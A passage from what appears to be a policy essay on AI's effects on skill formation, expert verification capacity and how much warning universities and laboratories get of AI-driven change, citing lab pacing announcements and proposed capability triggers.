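| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 | none |

As a rises, the level of ability that people can sustain falls slowly at first, then drops from 0.54 to zero between a = 0.58 and a = 0.60. Output on familiar work might show no sign of this, because AI is supplying the answers.

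In Battu's example, if ability has fallen below 0.05 by the time AI is withdrawn, it keeps falling, and only deliberate retraining brings it back. Above that threshold, ability can recover once AI is withdrawn, but more slowly than it fell. With AI in full use, it takes 3.9 units of time to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and 5.7 units to recover afterwards. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real thresholds.

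In the model, more AI use can also raise ability if the AI increases exploration, for example by asking people for their own diagnosis first or giving them competing hypotheses to test. Battu also suggests apprenticeships and protected time for practice. A single laboratory has too little reason to pay for these, because the juniors it trains may leave.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that AI will produce far more work than people can verify. They argue that people learn to verify work by first doing routine versions of it, so automating junior tasks reduces the future supply of checkers. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who write down what they know provide the data that trains their replacements. US employment figures fit this account fairly well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found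 that employment had fallen among young people in jobs that rely on written, standardised knowledge, and had grown among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Beginners would find it hard to act on this finding, because they normally gain practical knowledge in junior jobs.

Training juniors would only partly solve the checking problem. Suppose a laboratory has 20 experts who can each check 50 results a year, enough to check all 1,000 results that AI produces. If 5% of the experts leave each year and nobody replaces them, 12 remain after ten years and can check 600 results. If AI then produces 10,000 results a year, they can check 6% of them. Training enough juniors to keep 20 experts would raise that only to 10%. Most of the shortfall comes from the growth in AI output, so the laboratory also needs faster ways of checking.

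Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI models to check other AI models, because both may miss the same errors. This objection applies much less to the programs mathematicians already use to verify each step of a formal proof, but no such program can check whether a biologist's samples were contaminated. The case for training junior researchers is therefore strongest where results are hard to check without experience of producing them.

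### How much warning planners would get

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Universities and laboratories have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Planners can deal with an uncertain date by testing a plan against several futures. The safety report draws on four OECD scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Scenarios don't show which path the world is on, so they give no warning, whether change is gradual or sudden. But they can show a university that its hiring plan works only if progress slows. Scenarios also need frequent updates. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, those horizons grow tenfold between annual reports.

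Employment indicators give some warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month, much faster than most official statistics. If demand for researchers falls steadily from its peak to zero, analysts need a 10% fall before they can be sure of it, and the figures take three months to come out, the warning will arrive three months after demand has fallen by 10%.

| Time from peak demand to none | Analysts confirm the fall after | Warning left |
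|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 months | 40 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | none |

Even 40 months is too short for a doctorate, though it would be enough to finish current projects, stop admitting students and help people retrain. Eight months might be enough for one round of grants.

Measurements of AI itself can come earlier, because capability has to change before employment does. If the measured quantity doubles every d months, the warning is

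d × log₂(level that matters / level that triggers action) − delay in measuring

Planners might set a trigger at a twofold gain in coding speed from AI, when the level that matters is a 19-fold gain, as in Kokotajlo's estimate for the Automated Coder. The gain then has to double 3.25 times to get from the trigger to that level. If each doubling takes five months and measurement takes six months, planners get about ten months' warning. If each doubling takes two months, they get about two weeks. When change is fast, measuring sooner or setting a lower trigger helps much more than measuring precisely.

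Anthropic's acceleration threshold is roughly the point at which AI lets the company make two years' progress in one. METR's estimates are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has reached it. METR thinks models from July 2026 may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but METR's estimate of the pace of progress came out only in November. AI researchers may therefore get very little warning. A biologist whose field still needs laboratory robots would have more time.

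Anthropic was one of two companies that went further in late November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it was not a commitment triggered by a measurement. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is far too little to matter for anyone planning a career.

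OpenAI proposed something closer to a trigger, in which laboratories would agree on limits to AI capability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it as soon as they have trained a model, so it could give some warning even if capability jumped between one model and the next. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could stay under the limit while its AI kept getting better at research.

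Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This gives other fields more time before they can use the newest AI, but it also makes public models a worse guide to future capabilities. A chemist who judges progress by the models on sale could conclude that it has stalled while the company's own researchers are using much better models.
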